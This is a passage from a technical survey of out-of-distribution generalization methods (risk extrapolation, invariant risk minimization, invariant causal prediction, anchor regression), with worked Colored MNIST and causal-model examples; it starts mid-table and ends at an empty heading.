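| −1 | 2 and −1 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| −7 | 8 and −7 | 0.90 | 0.25 |

The colour predictor does better in the worst case over mixtures of the training domains, but the shape predictor does better once $\lambda_{\min}$ falls below −0.5. The weights in the last row reproduce the test domain exactly, because $8\times0.2-7\times0.1=0.9$ and the domains differ only in how often the colour is wrong. The perturbation set includes the test domain only if $\lambda_{\min}$ is −7 or lower, but a developer who chose −1 would still select the shape predictor, so REx can lead to the right choice even when the developer greatly underestimates the shift.

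If a predictor that combines colour with shape has equal training risks, it cannot do better than shape alone. Its risk changes linearly with the probability of a wrong colour, so equal risks at 0.1 and 0.2 imply the same risk at every other probability. At 0.5 the colour carries no information about the label, so the risk there cannot be below 0.25, the risk of using shape alone.

The logarithmic loss, which is often used to train classifiers, also depends on how confident the predictions are. With this loss, the best predictor over the set is the one fitted to the domain where colour is least informative. Its answers follow shape once $\lambda_{\min}$ is below −0.5, but colour still affects its confidence until $\lambda_{\min}$ reaches −3. At that point, the set first includes a domain in which colour is wrong half the time.

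### Negative probabilities

Because risk is linear in the distribution, an affine combination of risks is the risk on the same combination of distributions, which may not be a valid probability distribution. If the adversary puts a weight of 8 on the 0.1 domain and −7 on the 0.2 domain, the colour is wrong with a "probability" of $0.8-1.4=-0.6$. This is harmless in Colored MNIST because the colour predictor's worst case lies in the opposite direction, where the colour is wrong more often.

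With two domains and weights of $1+t$ and $-t$, the combination is a valid probability distribution only if no example is more than $(1+t)/t$ times as common in the second domain as in the first. In Colored MNIST, an image whose colour matches its label is 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, times as common in the 0.1 domain as in the 0.2 domain. The condition therefore holds up to $t=8$, where no image's colour matches its label.

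A single limit on extrapolation may suit some directions of change and be far too loose for others. In an example from Krueger and colleagues, a first feature is present in 40% or 60% of inputs and a second in 10% or 90%, with one training domain for each of the four combinations. With $\lambda_{\min}=-0.5$, the first feature's share ranges from 20% to 80%, which is reasonable, but the second's ranges from −70% to 170%, which includes impossible values.

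If the training domains have no examples in common, negative weights add no real distributions, but they still change the objective. Suppose the domains are daytime and night-time pictures, and two classifiers both have an error rate of 0.70 at night. By day, one has an error rate of 0.10 and the other 0.40. Group DRO ranks them equally. MM-REx with $\lambda_{\min}=-1$ gives the worse classifier a score of 1.00 and the better one 1.30, an error rate no real domain could produce, so it selects the worse one.

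Large weights also magnify sampling error. With 1,000 test images from each training domain, an estimated error rate of 0.25 has a standard error of about 0.014. When the weights are 8 and −7, the standard error of the combined estimate is about 0.15. A small difference between training risks may therefore be noise, and setting $\lambda_{\min}$ to a very negative value means treating that difference as evidence of a large shift.

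### The variance penalty

Krueger and colleagues expected a simpler version, V-REx, to be more practical. It minimises the sum of the training risks plus a penalty on their variance:

$$\sum_{e=1}^{m}R_e(f)+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(R_1(f),\dots,R_m(f)\big).$$

Setting $\beta=0$ gives ERM with equally weighted domains, and a very large $\beta$ prioritises making the risks equal. With two training domains, MM-REx penalises the absolute difference between the risks and V-REx penalises its square. The square changes smoothly as the risks become equal, which makes training more stable.

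In Colored MNIST, the colour predictor's risks sum to 0.3 and have a variance of 0.0025, while the shape predictor's sum to 0.5 and have zero variance. The shape predictor therefore has the lower V-REx objective when $\beta$ is above 80. This threshold would be different if the risks were logarithmic losses instead of error rates.

The variance penalty has no obvious perturbation set, but Xie and colleagues found one for a close relative that uses the standard deviation $s$ instead. Let $\bar R$ be the average training risk. If the weights can be negative, then

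$$\max_{\lambda}\sum_{e=1}^{m}\lambda_eR_e=\bar R+c\,s\quad\text{over}\quad\sum_{e=1}^{m}\lambda_e=1,\;\;\sum_{e=1}^{m}\Big(\lambda_e-\frac1m\Big)^2\le\frac{c^2}{m}.$$

The perturbation set is a ball around equal weights, and the adversary does best by changing each weight in proportion to how far that domain's risk is from the average. V-REx corresponds to an adversary that can choose any weights but is penalised for their squared distance from equal weights. This adversary moves further from equal weights when a predictor's risks differ more, so the effective size of the set depends on the predictor.

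Xie and colleagues also propose setting $c=1.96/\sqrt m$, treating the training domains as a random sample from a population of domains. With enough domains, $\bar R+cs$ exceeds the population's average risk about 97.5% of the time. For the two domains of Colored MNIST, $c$ is about 1.39 and the colour predictor scores $0.15+1.39\times0.05$, or 0.22. The rule selects colour over shape, because the shape predictor has the lower score only when $c$ is above 2. A developer can use a sample of domains to estimate the population's average risk, but colour errors of 0.1 and 0.2 in two domains are no reason to expect an error of 0.9 in another, so the developer has to supply that assumption.

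### Changes in the inputs alone

REx can also protect against covariate shift. In an example from Krueger and colleagues, a model has to guess whether each case is costly or cheap without seeing anything that distinguishes them. Calling a cheap case costly has a loss of 2, and calling a costly case cheap has a loss of 4. If a share $q$ of cases are costly and the model answers "cheap" with probability $p$, its risk is

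$$2(1-p)(1-q)+4pq.$$

Suppose 10% of cases are costly in one training domain and 20% in the other. ERM and group DRO both produce a model that always answers "cheap", with risks of 0.4 and 0.8. In a domain where every case is costly, its risk would be 4. The two training risks are equal only if $p=1/3$, and the risk is then 4/3 for every value of $q$. This is the lowest possible worst-case risk over all values of $q$, but if future domains resemble the training ones, it is much higher than the risk of always answering "cheap".

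Krueger and colleagues tested this kind of shift by also varying the mix of classes, digits or shades of colour between the Colored MNIST training domains. V-REx outperformed IRM in all three versions, but both methods needed careful tuning. In a random search with strong imbalances, only 4.4% of the V-REx settings did better than guessing when the classes varied, 23.7% when the digits varied and 2.0% when the shades varied. None of the IRM settings did better than guessing in any version.

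### Test results and tuning

The table shows accuracy on the standard version of Colored MNIST, as reported by Krueger and colleagues.

| Method | Training domains | Reversed test domain |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Worst training risk (group DRO) | 88.9% | 22.3% |
| MM-REx | 72.4% | 66.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| V-REx | 71.5% | 68.7% |
| Network trained without colour | 73.5% | 73.0% |

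The results match the calculation. ERM and group DRO rely mainly on colour, while the other methods have lower training accuracy but come fairly close to the best possible 75% in the test domain. V-REx, IRM and MM-REx differ by at most 2.6 percentage points there, and each beats group DRO by more than 40.

Krueger and colleagues note that the results for V-REx, MM-REx and IRM come from tuning on the test set. All three methods use settings that Arjovsky and others chose for the original IRM experiment using the test domain. The results show that these methods can find the shape predictor, but not that a developer without test data would find the right settings. Validation images from the training domains would favour models that rely on colour, since colour predicts the label correctly for 85% of them and shape for only 75%. When Krueger and colleagues used such images for model selection,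 V-REx averaged 52.1% and ERM 52.0% on a benchmark version of Colored MNIST.

The timing of the penalty matters as much as its size. Krueger and colleagues got the best results by increasing it sharply after about 100 passes through the data. If the penalty is strong from the start, the network learns to give the same answer for every image, which equalises the risks but is useless. If the increase comes too late, the network has already memorised the training images. All the training risks are then close to zero, so they are nearly equal even though the network still relies on colour. Krueger and colleagues suggest increasing the penalty when the network begins to overfit, which a developer can detect without test data. They formed this hypothesis from Colored MNIST runs, so it needs testing on other tasks.

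The experiments with simulated robots avoided this problem by tuning on one task and testing on two others. Each robot observed noisy measurements of its state, along with clean copies of some of them. The copies were multiplied by 1 or 2 in the training domains and by 3 in the test domain. V-REx outperformed both ERM and IRM. The shift is a larger version of the one in training, as REx assumes, but tripling the copies does not generally produce an affine combination of the two training distributions, so the perturbation set does not explain this success. More likely, the penalty on unequal risks discouraged the network from using the copies.

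### When equal risks reveal causes

In Colored MNIST, equal risks lead to the predictor that uses a cause of the label, the digit's shape, and ignores an effect of it, the colour. Krueger and colleagues prove that this happens more generally in linear models, where each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus independent noise. Their theorem has four conditions:

- The inputs include every direct cause of the target.
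- The domains result from interventions on the inputs, which change how those inputs arise but leave the target's own mechanism alone.
- The noise in the target has the same variance in every domain.
- For each input, there are at least three domains that fix it at different values.

A linear predictor with the same mean squared error in all these domains must then have the true causal coefficients, including a coefficient of zero for any input that is not a direct cause.

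The proof is by contradiction. Suppose some of the predictor's coefficients are wrong. Among the inputs with wrong coefficients, choose an input $X_j$ that has no effect on the others. Let $a\neq0$ be the error in its coefficient. If an intervention fixes $X_j$ at $x$, the prediction error is $ax$ plus a remainder that does not depend on $x$. The mean squared error is therefore a quadratic function of $x$. A quadratic cannot have the same value at three different points, so the risks cannot all be equal.

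Two interventions may not be enough to show that a predictor is wrong. Suppose the target is $2X$ plus noise with variance 1, and the predictor is $1.5X$. Its risk is $0.25x^2+1$, which is 1.25 at both $x=1$ and $x=-1$. In a third domain with $x=2$, the risk is 2, which reveals the error.

This theorem only needs the average squared errors to match across domains, whereas invariant causal prediction, an earlier method, needs the whole distribution of errors to match. The theorem still requires thirty domains for ten inputs, and few datasets have that many well-chosen interventions.

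A second theorem drops the restriction to linear models. It applies to any loss that is lowest only when the predictor reports the true probabilities, and to every possible intervention on the inputs. If the target is equally hard to predict at every input, the predictor that satisfies REx is the target's causal mechanism. However, the theorem requires an infinite set of domains, and neither theorem covers a deep network trained on a handful of domains.

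### Domains with different amounts of noise

REx can select the wrong variable if the target is noisier in some domains than in others. Krueger and colleagues analyse a model in which $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$. In a simple version,

$$Y=X_1+N_Y,\qquad X_2=Y+N_2,$$

where $N_Y$ and $N_2$ are independent noise. Predicting $Y$ from its cause $X_1$ has a risk equal to the variance of $N_Y$, and predicting it from its effect $X_2$ has a risk equal to the variance of $N_2$.

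If the domains differ only in the variance of $N_2$, requiring equal risks rules out any use of $X_2$, and REx finds the causal predictor. But suppose the variance of $N_Y$ is 1 in one domain and 4 in the other, while the variance of $N_2$ is 2 in both. The causal predictor now has risks of 1 and 4. Predicting from $X_2$ has a risk of 2 in both domains, so REx predicts $Y$ from its effect $X_2$ alone.

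Whether this is a mistake depends on the test domains. If only the noise in $Y$ changes, predicting from $X_2$ remains safe however large that noise becomes. If the variance of $N_2$ rises to 20, the risk of predicting from $X_2$ also rises to 20, while the causal predictor's risk stays the same. REx protects against the kinds of change that occur across the training domains, which here is a change in the target's noise.

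In simulations with this kind of noise, REx sometimes gave large weights to inputs that did not cause the target. In one version, the mean squared error of those weights was 19.2 for REx and 0.10 for IRM. IRM has an advantage here because it only needs the target's average, given its causes, to stay the same across domains. Krueger and colleagues tried subtracting each domain's target variance as a baseline, but this didn't solve the problem and made results worse where the noise was constant. The target's variance includes variation that its causes explain, so it is only an upper bound on the noise. As with Agarwal and Zhang's regret, a good baseline requires knowing how well the best predictor could do in each domain.

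### How much harder extrapolation is

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, question whether affine combinations capture what makes extrapolation difficult. They point out that the adversary in MM-REx still chooses from a finite list, which contains $m$ extreme affine combinations instead of the $m$ training domains it would contain with mixtures. Each combination puts the largest permitted weight on one domain and $\lambda_{\min}$ on all the others.

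This makes the adversary's choice easy to calculate, but the larger set still matters. In Colored MNIST both lists have two entries, yet group DRO selects a classifier that uses colour and MM-REx selects one that uses shape. The developer's problem can also become harder, because subtracting one convex function from another may leave a non-convex one. Training can then get stuck at a poor solution even when every training risk is convex.

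Rosenfeld and colleagues replace the single choice with a repeated game. In each round, the learner chooses a predictor, the adversary chooses weights on the domains, and the learner incurs the resulting risk. The learner then sees the adversary's choice and can update its predictor. Its regret after $T$ rounds is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single predictor in hindsight. The training risks are strongly convex, meaning they curve upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere.

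If the adversary can choose only mixtures, the worst-case regret of any method grows at least as fast as $\log T$, even if the method knows all the training domains in advance. ERM, which here means retraining on all the domains seen so far, achieves this rate, so no method can improve on it by more than a constant factor.

If the adversary can choose affine combinations and react to the learner's choices, no algorithm can guarantee that its average regret falls to zero. The proof uses two training risks that are non-negative and strongly convex. With weights as low as −0.5, they are $b^2$ and $b^4+b^2$ for a model with one parameter $b$. Weights of 1.5 and −0.5 give

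$$1.5\,b^2-0.5\,(b^4+b^2)=b^2-0.5\,b^4,$$

which is −4 at $b=2$. The proof compares the learner with a fixed predictor that benefits from such negative losses. Squared error can never be negative in a real domain, so this result depends on negative probabilities.

Rosenfeld and colleagues also consider a weaker adversary that must fix its whole sequence of choices in advance. Driving average regret to zero is still NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it unless P = NP. Their proof uses the problem of finding the largest group of points in a network that have no direct links between them. An affine combination of two strongly convex risks can encode this problem so that the lowest possible loss is one divided by the size of the largest group. An efficient learner would therefore give a good estimate of that size, and computing such an estimate is known to be NP-hard. This proof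 does not use negative losses.

The amount of experience needed rises less sharply. Regret against the weaker adversary grows at least as fast as $\sqrt T$. A noisy version of ERM, which adds a random linear term to the total loss before minimising it, achieves this rate if it can solve the hard minimisation problem. Ignoring constants, the average regret after 10,000 rounds would be about 0.001 for mixtures and 0.01 for affine combinations.

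These results do not show that ERM is best for the one-shot objective, where the model has to do well in a new domain before it can learn from it. Colored MNIST illustrates the difference, although its error rates do not meet the conditions of the theorems. Suppose a learner trains on the two original domains, then faces the reversed domain for 100 rounds. It retrains after each round, giving equal weight to each original domain and each past round. ERM starts with the colour predictor, which has an error rate of 0.9 in the first round. This raises the colour predictor's average error over the three domains to 0.4, so ERM switches to shape. After nine reversed rounds, it switches to predicting from the reversed colours, with an error rate of 0.1. Its average regret over all 100 rounds is only 0.02. A developer who deploys the first ERM model without retraining it has an error rate of 0.9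 in the reversed domain, where the shape predictor would have an error rate of 0.25.

Rosenfeld and colleagues say that their game supplements the one-shot setting. They argue that regret is a more realistic measure when test domains are not chosen by an opponent and the model can adapt, while the one-shot worst case suits applications where a single failure is very costly. Both problems involve minimising functions that may not be convex, but the NP-hardness of the repeated game does not establish how hard the one-shot problem is.

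Their broader doubt, that reweighting the training domains may be the wrong way to model extrapolation, does apply to the one-shot goal. An affine combination of the training domains gives zero probability to any example that has zero probability in all of them, so lowering $\lambda_{\min}$ can reverse the relation between colour and label but cannot add a third colour.

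## Every intervention that spares the target's mechanism

A causal model specifies how each variable arises and what happens when that process changes, so it can describe inputs that no reweighting of the training domains produces. This suggests a different perturbation set, containing every domain that results from changing how the inputs arise, by any amount, while the process that produces the target stays the same.

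A structural causal model has one equation for each variable, which gives its value as a function of its direct causes and random noise. The causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. An intervention replaces one or more equations and leaves the others unchanged. If a disease causes a cough, for example, cough medicine changes the equation for the cough but not the one for the disease, so a cough becomes a less reliable sign of disease. Jakobsen (2021), in *Causality and Generalizability*, stresses that an ordinary statistical model describes only the distribution that produced the data. Conclusions about interventions also need causal assumptions, some of which observational data cannot refute.

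### Why the worst case rules out effects of the target

Add a shift $t$ to the earlier model in which $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$. For example, $X_1$ could be exposure to a toxin, $Y$ the severity of a disease and $X_2$ the reading on a hospital's instrument, which is off by an amount $t$ that differs between hospitals:

$$Y=X_1+N_Y,\qquad X_2=Y+N_2+t.$$

Let $X_1$ and the two noise terms be independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The error of a linear predictor $b_1X_1+b_2X_2$ is

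$$Y-b_1X_1-b_2X_2=(1-b_1-b_2)X_1+(1-b_2)N_Y-b_2N_2-b_2t,$$

so its mean squared error is

$$R_t=(1-b_1-b_2)^2+(1-b_2)^2+b_2^2+b_2^2t^2.$$

If $b_2$ is not zero, the last term grows without limit as $t$ grows. Adding a constant to the predictor doesn't help, because no single constant cancels every shift. Only predictors with $b_2=0$ have a finite worst-case risk, and the best of these has $b_1=1$. Its risk is 1 in every domain, although a predictor that also used $X_2$ could reach 0.5 where $t=0$.

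Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues state the general result in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) that a predictor is optimal over this perturbation set if and only if it uses only the direct causes of the target. Their set also lets the amount of noise in the target vary, but only within a finite range, because unlimited noise would give every predictor an infinite worst-case risk.

The causal predictor can have the lowest worst-case risk even when the shifts are limited. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen et al.) proves that one suitable domain is enough. Suppose one hospital's instrument is broken and gives random readings unrelated to the patient. No predictor has a risk below 1 there, since $X_2$ is useless and $X_1$ leaves the noise $N_Y$ unexplained. The causal predictor has a risk of 1 everywhere, so no predictor has a lower worst-case risk. The argument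 also covers nonlinear relations, and hidden variables that affect both the inputs and the target, as long as some intervention in the set makes the inputs independent of those variables.

Adding a domain where the input is independent of the hidden variables can make the best predictor identifiable. Christiansen and colleagues describe a model with a hidden variable whose scale has no effect on the training distribution. If every intervention in $\mathcal{F}$ sets the input to a multiple of the hidden variable, the best predictor depends on that scale, which cannot be learned from any amount of training data. If $\mathcal{F}$ also contains a domain where the input is independent of the hidden variable, the causal predictor is optimal whatever the scale.

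### Finding the causes by testing residuals

A developer who doesn't know the causal graph can use the training domains to look for the causes. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, start from the fact that the distribution of the target given all its direct causes is the same in every domain, provided no intervention acts on the target itself. Their method, invariant causal prediction, has three steps:

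1. For every subset of the inputs, including the empty one, fit a regression of the target on that subset.
2. Test whether the residuals, the differences between the actual and predicted values, have the same distribution in every domain. A fast version compares only their means and variances.
3. Discard the subsets that fail, and report the inputs that belong to every remaining subset.

If the test is valid at the 5% level, there is at least a 95% chance that every reported input is a direct cause, because the test rejects the true set of direct causes at most 5% of the time. When the test does not reject the true set, that set is among the remaining subsets, so any input common to all of them is a direct cause.

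The method's result depends on which variables change between domains. The table shows this result for the hospital model with unlimited data, assuming no two changes happen to cancel out.

| Inputs in the regression | Only the mean of $X_1$ changes | Only the shift in $X_2$ changes | Both change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| $X_1$ | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| $X_2$ | Fails | Fails | Fails |
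| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| **Reported as causes** | $X_1$ | None | $X_1$ |

If only the instruments differ, the distribution of $Y$ is the same at every hospital, so the empty subset passes and the method identifies no causes. It also identifies none when there is only one domain. Interventions on an effect of the target can rule out that effect as a cause, but they do not reveal the causes. Peters and colleagues prove that in linear models with Gaussian noise, a separate intervention on each input is enough to identify every cause. A single intervention is usually enough if it acts on a cause that all the other causes affect.

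In one of their examples from gene-knockout experiments, the activity of the gene YMR321C varied more when researchers had disabled other genes, so the empty subset failed the test. After accounting for the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, the difference was no longer significant. This makes the second gene a plausible cause, but a test can also miss a difference because there are too few data. *Discussion of Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen* (2016) welcomes the method but points out that causal findings are hard to validate using only the data at hand.

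The method is also hard to scale because it tests every subset of the inputs, and twenty inputs have more than a million subsets. The inputs have to be meaningful variables, and a single pixel rarely causes the target. If the noise in the target differs between domains, the residuals differ even for the true causes, so the test rejects them.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed to overcome these limits, learns a representation instead of choosing a subset. A representation $\Phi$ turns the raw input into features, and a classifier $w$ turns the features into a prediction. The requirement that one classifier be optimal in every training domain becomes a constraint:

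$$\min_{\Phi,w}\sum_eR_e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R_e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\;\text{ for every training domain } e.$$

The constraint excludes features whose relation to the target varies, while minimising the sum of risks rules out useless solutions, such as a representation that discards the whole input.

The motivating example for IRM uses the equations of the hospital model without the shift, but $X_1$ and $N_Y$ both have a variance of 10 in one domain and 20 in the other. The best weight on $X_1$ alone is 1 in both domains. The best weight on $X_2$ alone is 0.952 in the first and 0.976 in the second, and the weights in a regression on both inputs also vary between domains. IRM therefore keeps only $X_1$. Invariant causal prediction would reject $X_1$ because the residuals from regressing on it have different variances in the two domains.

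The constraint contains a separate minimisation for each domain, which makes it hard to enforce. Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a penalty, in a version called IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi}\sum_e\Big[R_e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1}R_e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big].$$

Here $\Phi$ is the whole predictor and $w$ is a number that multiplies its output. The gradient is zero in a domain if scaling all the predictions slightly up or down would not reduce the risk there. The predictor $0.96X_2$, for example, has a positive penalty because its predictions are slightly too large for the first domain and too small for the second. The setting $\lambda$ controls how much invariance counts relative to training risk.

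On simulated data with three training domains, ten causes of the target and ten effects, IRM estimated the weights more accurately than ERM and invariant causal prediction in all eight versions of the experiment.

### How many domains IRM needs

IRM can fail if there are too few training domains, even with unlimited data from each. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses a model with two kinds of features. Invariant features have the same relation to the label in every domain, while environmental features have a relation to it that varies between domains. The developer observes a mixture of the two.

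Suppose the label $y$ is 1 or −1 and there are two environmental features, each with variance 1. Their means are $2y$ and $y$ in the first training domain, and $y$ and $2y$ in the second. Each feature's relation to the label changes between domains, but their sum has a mean of $3y$ in both, so the same classifier on the sum is optimal in both. IRM cannot distinguish the sum from a truly invariant feature, and uses the sum because doing so lowers the training risk. A classifier that predicts the label from the sign of the sum would misclassify 1.7% of training examples, but 98.3% of examples in a test domain where the means are $-2y$ and $-y$.

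A third training domain with means of $3y$ and $y$ would reveal the problem, because the sum's mean there is $4y$. No other weighted sum of the two features has the same mean in all three domains. Each new domain adds one condition that a misleading combination must satisfy. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that if the features mix linearly, the IRM optimum is the best invariant predictor only when there are more training domains than environmental features, apart from degenerate cases. With fewer domains, the optimum relies on environmental features. A predictor that uses only environmental features may even satisfy the constraint and have a lower training risk than the best invariant predictor.

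Arjovsky and colleagues' theorem is slightly more demanding. For $d$ inputs and a representation with $r$ independent features, it requires more than $d-r+d/r$ domains. With ten invariant and ten environmental features, that is at least 13 domains, compared with 11 in Rosenfeld and colleagues' result. Arjovsky and colleagues call their theorem pessimistic and report that two domains are often enough in practice. Their simulations partly support this, since IRM did well with three domains and twenty inputs. However, the simulations tested whether IRM came closer to the causal weights than other methods, not whether it found them exactly. An image could have hundreds of environmental features, but few datasets have hundreds of domains.

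### What the practical penalty misses

Even when there are enough domains for the IRM constraint, the IRMv1 penalty may not enforce it. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) shows that IRMv1 can miss natural invariances in very simple problems and then do worse than ERM in new domains.

For example, suppose the label and two inputs are each 1 or −1, and the inputs are independent given the label. The first input agrees with the label 90% of the time in every domain. The second agrees 80% and 75% of the time in the two training domains, and 10% in the test domain. The predictor is a weighted sum of the inputs, and the loss is squared error.

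| Predictor | Weight on first input | Weight on second input | Average training risk | Test risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First input only | 0.80 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| ERM | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| IRMv1, very large $\lambda$ | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.76 |

The IRMv1 predictor has a penalty of zero because multiplying all its predictions by the same number cannot improve them in either domain. With these weights, the penalty is zero no matter how often the second input agrees with the label, so more domains of this kind would not help. The full IRM constraint would exclude this predictor if $w$ could be any function, because each of the four input combinations has its own prediction, and the best adjustment to each prediction differs between domains.

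This failure occurs only if the first input agrees with the label more than about 85% of the time. At 75%, which is how often digit shape agrees with the label in Colored MNIST, the only predictors with zero penalty are the one that uses the first input alone and a useless one that always predicts 0. IRM's success on that dataset is therefore weak evidence that the penalty works elsewhere.

### Nonlinear relations

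If the features mix nonlinearly, having more domains than environmental features no longer guarantees that IRM succeeds. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only invariant features in a region containing almost all the training data and behaves like ERM everywhere else, so its IRM penalty is tiny. With 1,000 environmental features, the share of training data outside that region can be less than one in a trillion. Data from a moderately different test domain lie almost entirely outside it. If the environmental features' relation to the label reverses strongly enough in that domain, the predictor is wrong on nearly every example.

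This proves that the penalised objective allows such a predictor, but it does not prove that training a neural network will find it. Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that it will often be preferred in high dimensions, because its training risk is slightly lower than the invariant predictor's. They add that collecting domains that cover the whole range of environmental features could prevent the failure, but they would then expect ERM to work just as well.

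Even a developer who has found the true causes can see their effect only at the values that occur in training. If the relation can be any continuous function, the error beyond those values has no limit. Christiansen and colleagues prove two positive results for perturbation sets that include an intervention making the inputs independent of the hidden variables. If the training data identify the causal function wherever training inputs occur, and no intervention moves the inputs outside that range, the developer can find an optimal predictor. If interventions do move the inputs outside it, the function's values within the range must determine its values everywhere else. Cubic polynomials meet this condition, as do smooth functions that continue as straight lines beyond the observed range.

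Data from within the training range cannot confirm an assumption about what happens outside it. Suppose the true relation is $Y=X_1^2$ plus noise, and the training inputs lie between 0 and 1. The curve has a slope of 2 at $X_1=1$, so extending it in a straight line from there predicts 5 at $X_1=3$, where the true average is 9. Christiansen and colleagues' method, NILE, relies on this straight-line assumption, although they note that other extrapolation rules could replace it.

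### Whether the conditions hold in practice

Recent papers disagree less about whether invariance is a good goal than about whether a few training domains are enough to achieve it. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) defends invariance as an aim of learning, using Arjovsky and colleagues' three-variable example, in which the invariant regression recovers the process that generates the target and also predicts well in new domains. The example is a good argument for the goal, but its inputs are already separate variables with linear relations, so it provides little evidence about learning from pixels.

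Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* that methods such as IRM are guaranteed to succeed with a finite number of domains if the training domains together cover every combination of causal and environmental factors. For the cow classifier, this would mean every kind of animal on every kind of background. A developer with a few domains cannot verify this condition, and by Rosenfeld and colleagues' argument, ERM would probably do well if it held. Vuong and colleagues also warn that methods that encourage invariance can violate conditions necessary for success, such as keeping all the invariant information about the label, and give this as a reason such methods often fail to beat ERM.

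*Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) points out that methods like IRM do not explicitly rely on a causal model, although researchers often use one to justify them. It uses the Neural-TR algorithm to calculate the worst-case risk of IRM's predictor instead of assuming the predictor is robust.

All these methods also need data divided into suitable domains. *Feature Matching Intervention* (2025) notes that IRM is the same as ERM when there is only one domain. Many datasets no longer record these divisions. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of MNIST, whose creators shuffled together digits by different writers and so discarded information about what stays the same across writers. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) describes ZIN, a method that infers the domains from other information about each example.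 ZIN assumes that the training domains are mixtures of a fixed number of distinct underlying ones.

*Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* (Cheng et al., 2026) constructs its own domains by grouping reasoning problems that share the same logical structure, because existing datasets are not divided this way. As with Zaazou and Thomas's pasted birds, the assumption about what can change comes from the people who build the data.

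## Shifts of bounded strength: narrow and broad sets compared

The causal predictor is optimal when interventions on the inputs can be arbitrarily large, but most real changes are limited. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2019) proposes a linear method in which a parameter, $\gamma$, sets the strength of the shifts in the perturbation set. Setting $\gamma=1$ gives ordinary least squares, which is ERM for a linear predictor with squared error. Under some conditions, the predictor approaches the causal one as $\gamma$ grows. In small examples, one can calculate every error by hand and see what a developer gains and loses by broadening the set.

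### The anchor and the penalty

An anchor is a variable $A$ that affects other variables in the model but is not affected by them. It is often the label of a domain, such as a city or a day, and the developer needs it only during training. The inputs $X$, the target $Y$ and any hidden variables $H$ are weighted sums of their causes, of the anchor and of independent noise.

The anchor may act on the inputs, the hidden variables, the target or all of them. Instrumental variables regression, a standard way to estimate causal effects in economics, is stricter because it needs a variable that affects the target only through the inputs. Bühlmann (2018) explains in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* that the anchor is so named because nothing else in the system moves it, so it remains a "static pole".

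Suppose there is one input, all variables have mean zero, and the predictor is $bX$. Write $P_A(Y-bX)$ for the average error at a given value of the anchor. Anchor regression minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\big((Y-bX)-P_A(Y-bX)\big)^2\big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\big(P_A(Y-bX)\big)^2\big].$$

If the anchor is a city label, the first term measures how much errors vary within cities, and the second measures how far each city's average error is from zero. With $\gamma=0$ the method ignores differences between cities. A very large $\gamma$ forces the predictions to be right on average in every city, if any predictor can achieve this.

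To compute the estimate, the developer splits each variable into its city average and the deviation from that average, multiplies the averages by $\sqrt\gamma$, adds the deviations back, and runs an ordinary regression. Rothenhäusler and colleagues describe the altered data as artificially perturbed. If $\gamma$ is above 1, the city averages are further apart than in the real data.

### Why the penalty is a worst case

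Let $M$ be the matrix that describes how the anchor moves the other variables, so that it adds $MA$ to them in training. In a test domain, a shift $M\delta$ takes the place of $MA$. The perturbation set contains every such shift in which $\delta$ is uncorrelated with the noise and

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta\delta^{\top}]\preceq\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[AA^{\top}].$$

For a single anchor, the mean square of $\delta$ is at most $\gamma$ times the anchor's mean square in training. With $\gamma=5$, a constant shift can be up to $\sqrt5$, or about 2.24, times the anchor's root mean square. For several anchors, the same limit applies to every weighted sum of them. The set contains only shifts in directions in which the anchors moved the variables during training.

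Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that for every predictor, the penalised objective equals the worst-case squared error over this set. The proof has four steps:

1. The model is linear, so the prediction error is a weighted sum of the noise and the shift, $w^{\top}(\varepsilon+v)$, where $v$ is the shift and the weights $w$ depend on the predictor.
2. The shift is uncorrelated with the noise, so the mean squared error is $\mathbb{E}[(w^{\top}\varepsilon)^2]+\mathbb{E}[(w^{\top}v)^2]$. The adversary controls only the second term.
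3. The limit on $\delta$ keeps that term at or below $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[(w^{\top}MA)^2]$. The adversary reaches this value by multiplying the training shifts by $\sqrt\gamma$.
4. In the training data, $w^{\top}MA$ is the average error at a given value of the anchor, and $w^{\top}\varepsilon$ is the rest of the error. These are the two parts of the objective.

The developer therefore doesn't need to know the causal graph, the hidden variables or the matrix $M$. The theorem also shows that ordinary least squares, which is the case $\gamma=1$, is optimal for shifts no stronger than those in training.

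Rothenhäusler and colleagues point out that ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients towards zero, also guards against a perturbation set in which the test inputs may contain extra measurement error of limited size. Anchor regression can move a coefficient towards a value other than zero, or increase it.

The proof depends on linearity. The same penalty works with nonlinear predictors, but Rothenhäusler and colleagues say that the corresponding set of shifts is then harder to describe. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) applies the penalty to boosted decision trees using hospital data.

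### The trade-off in numbers

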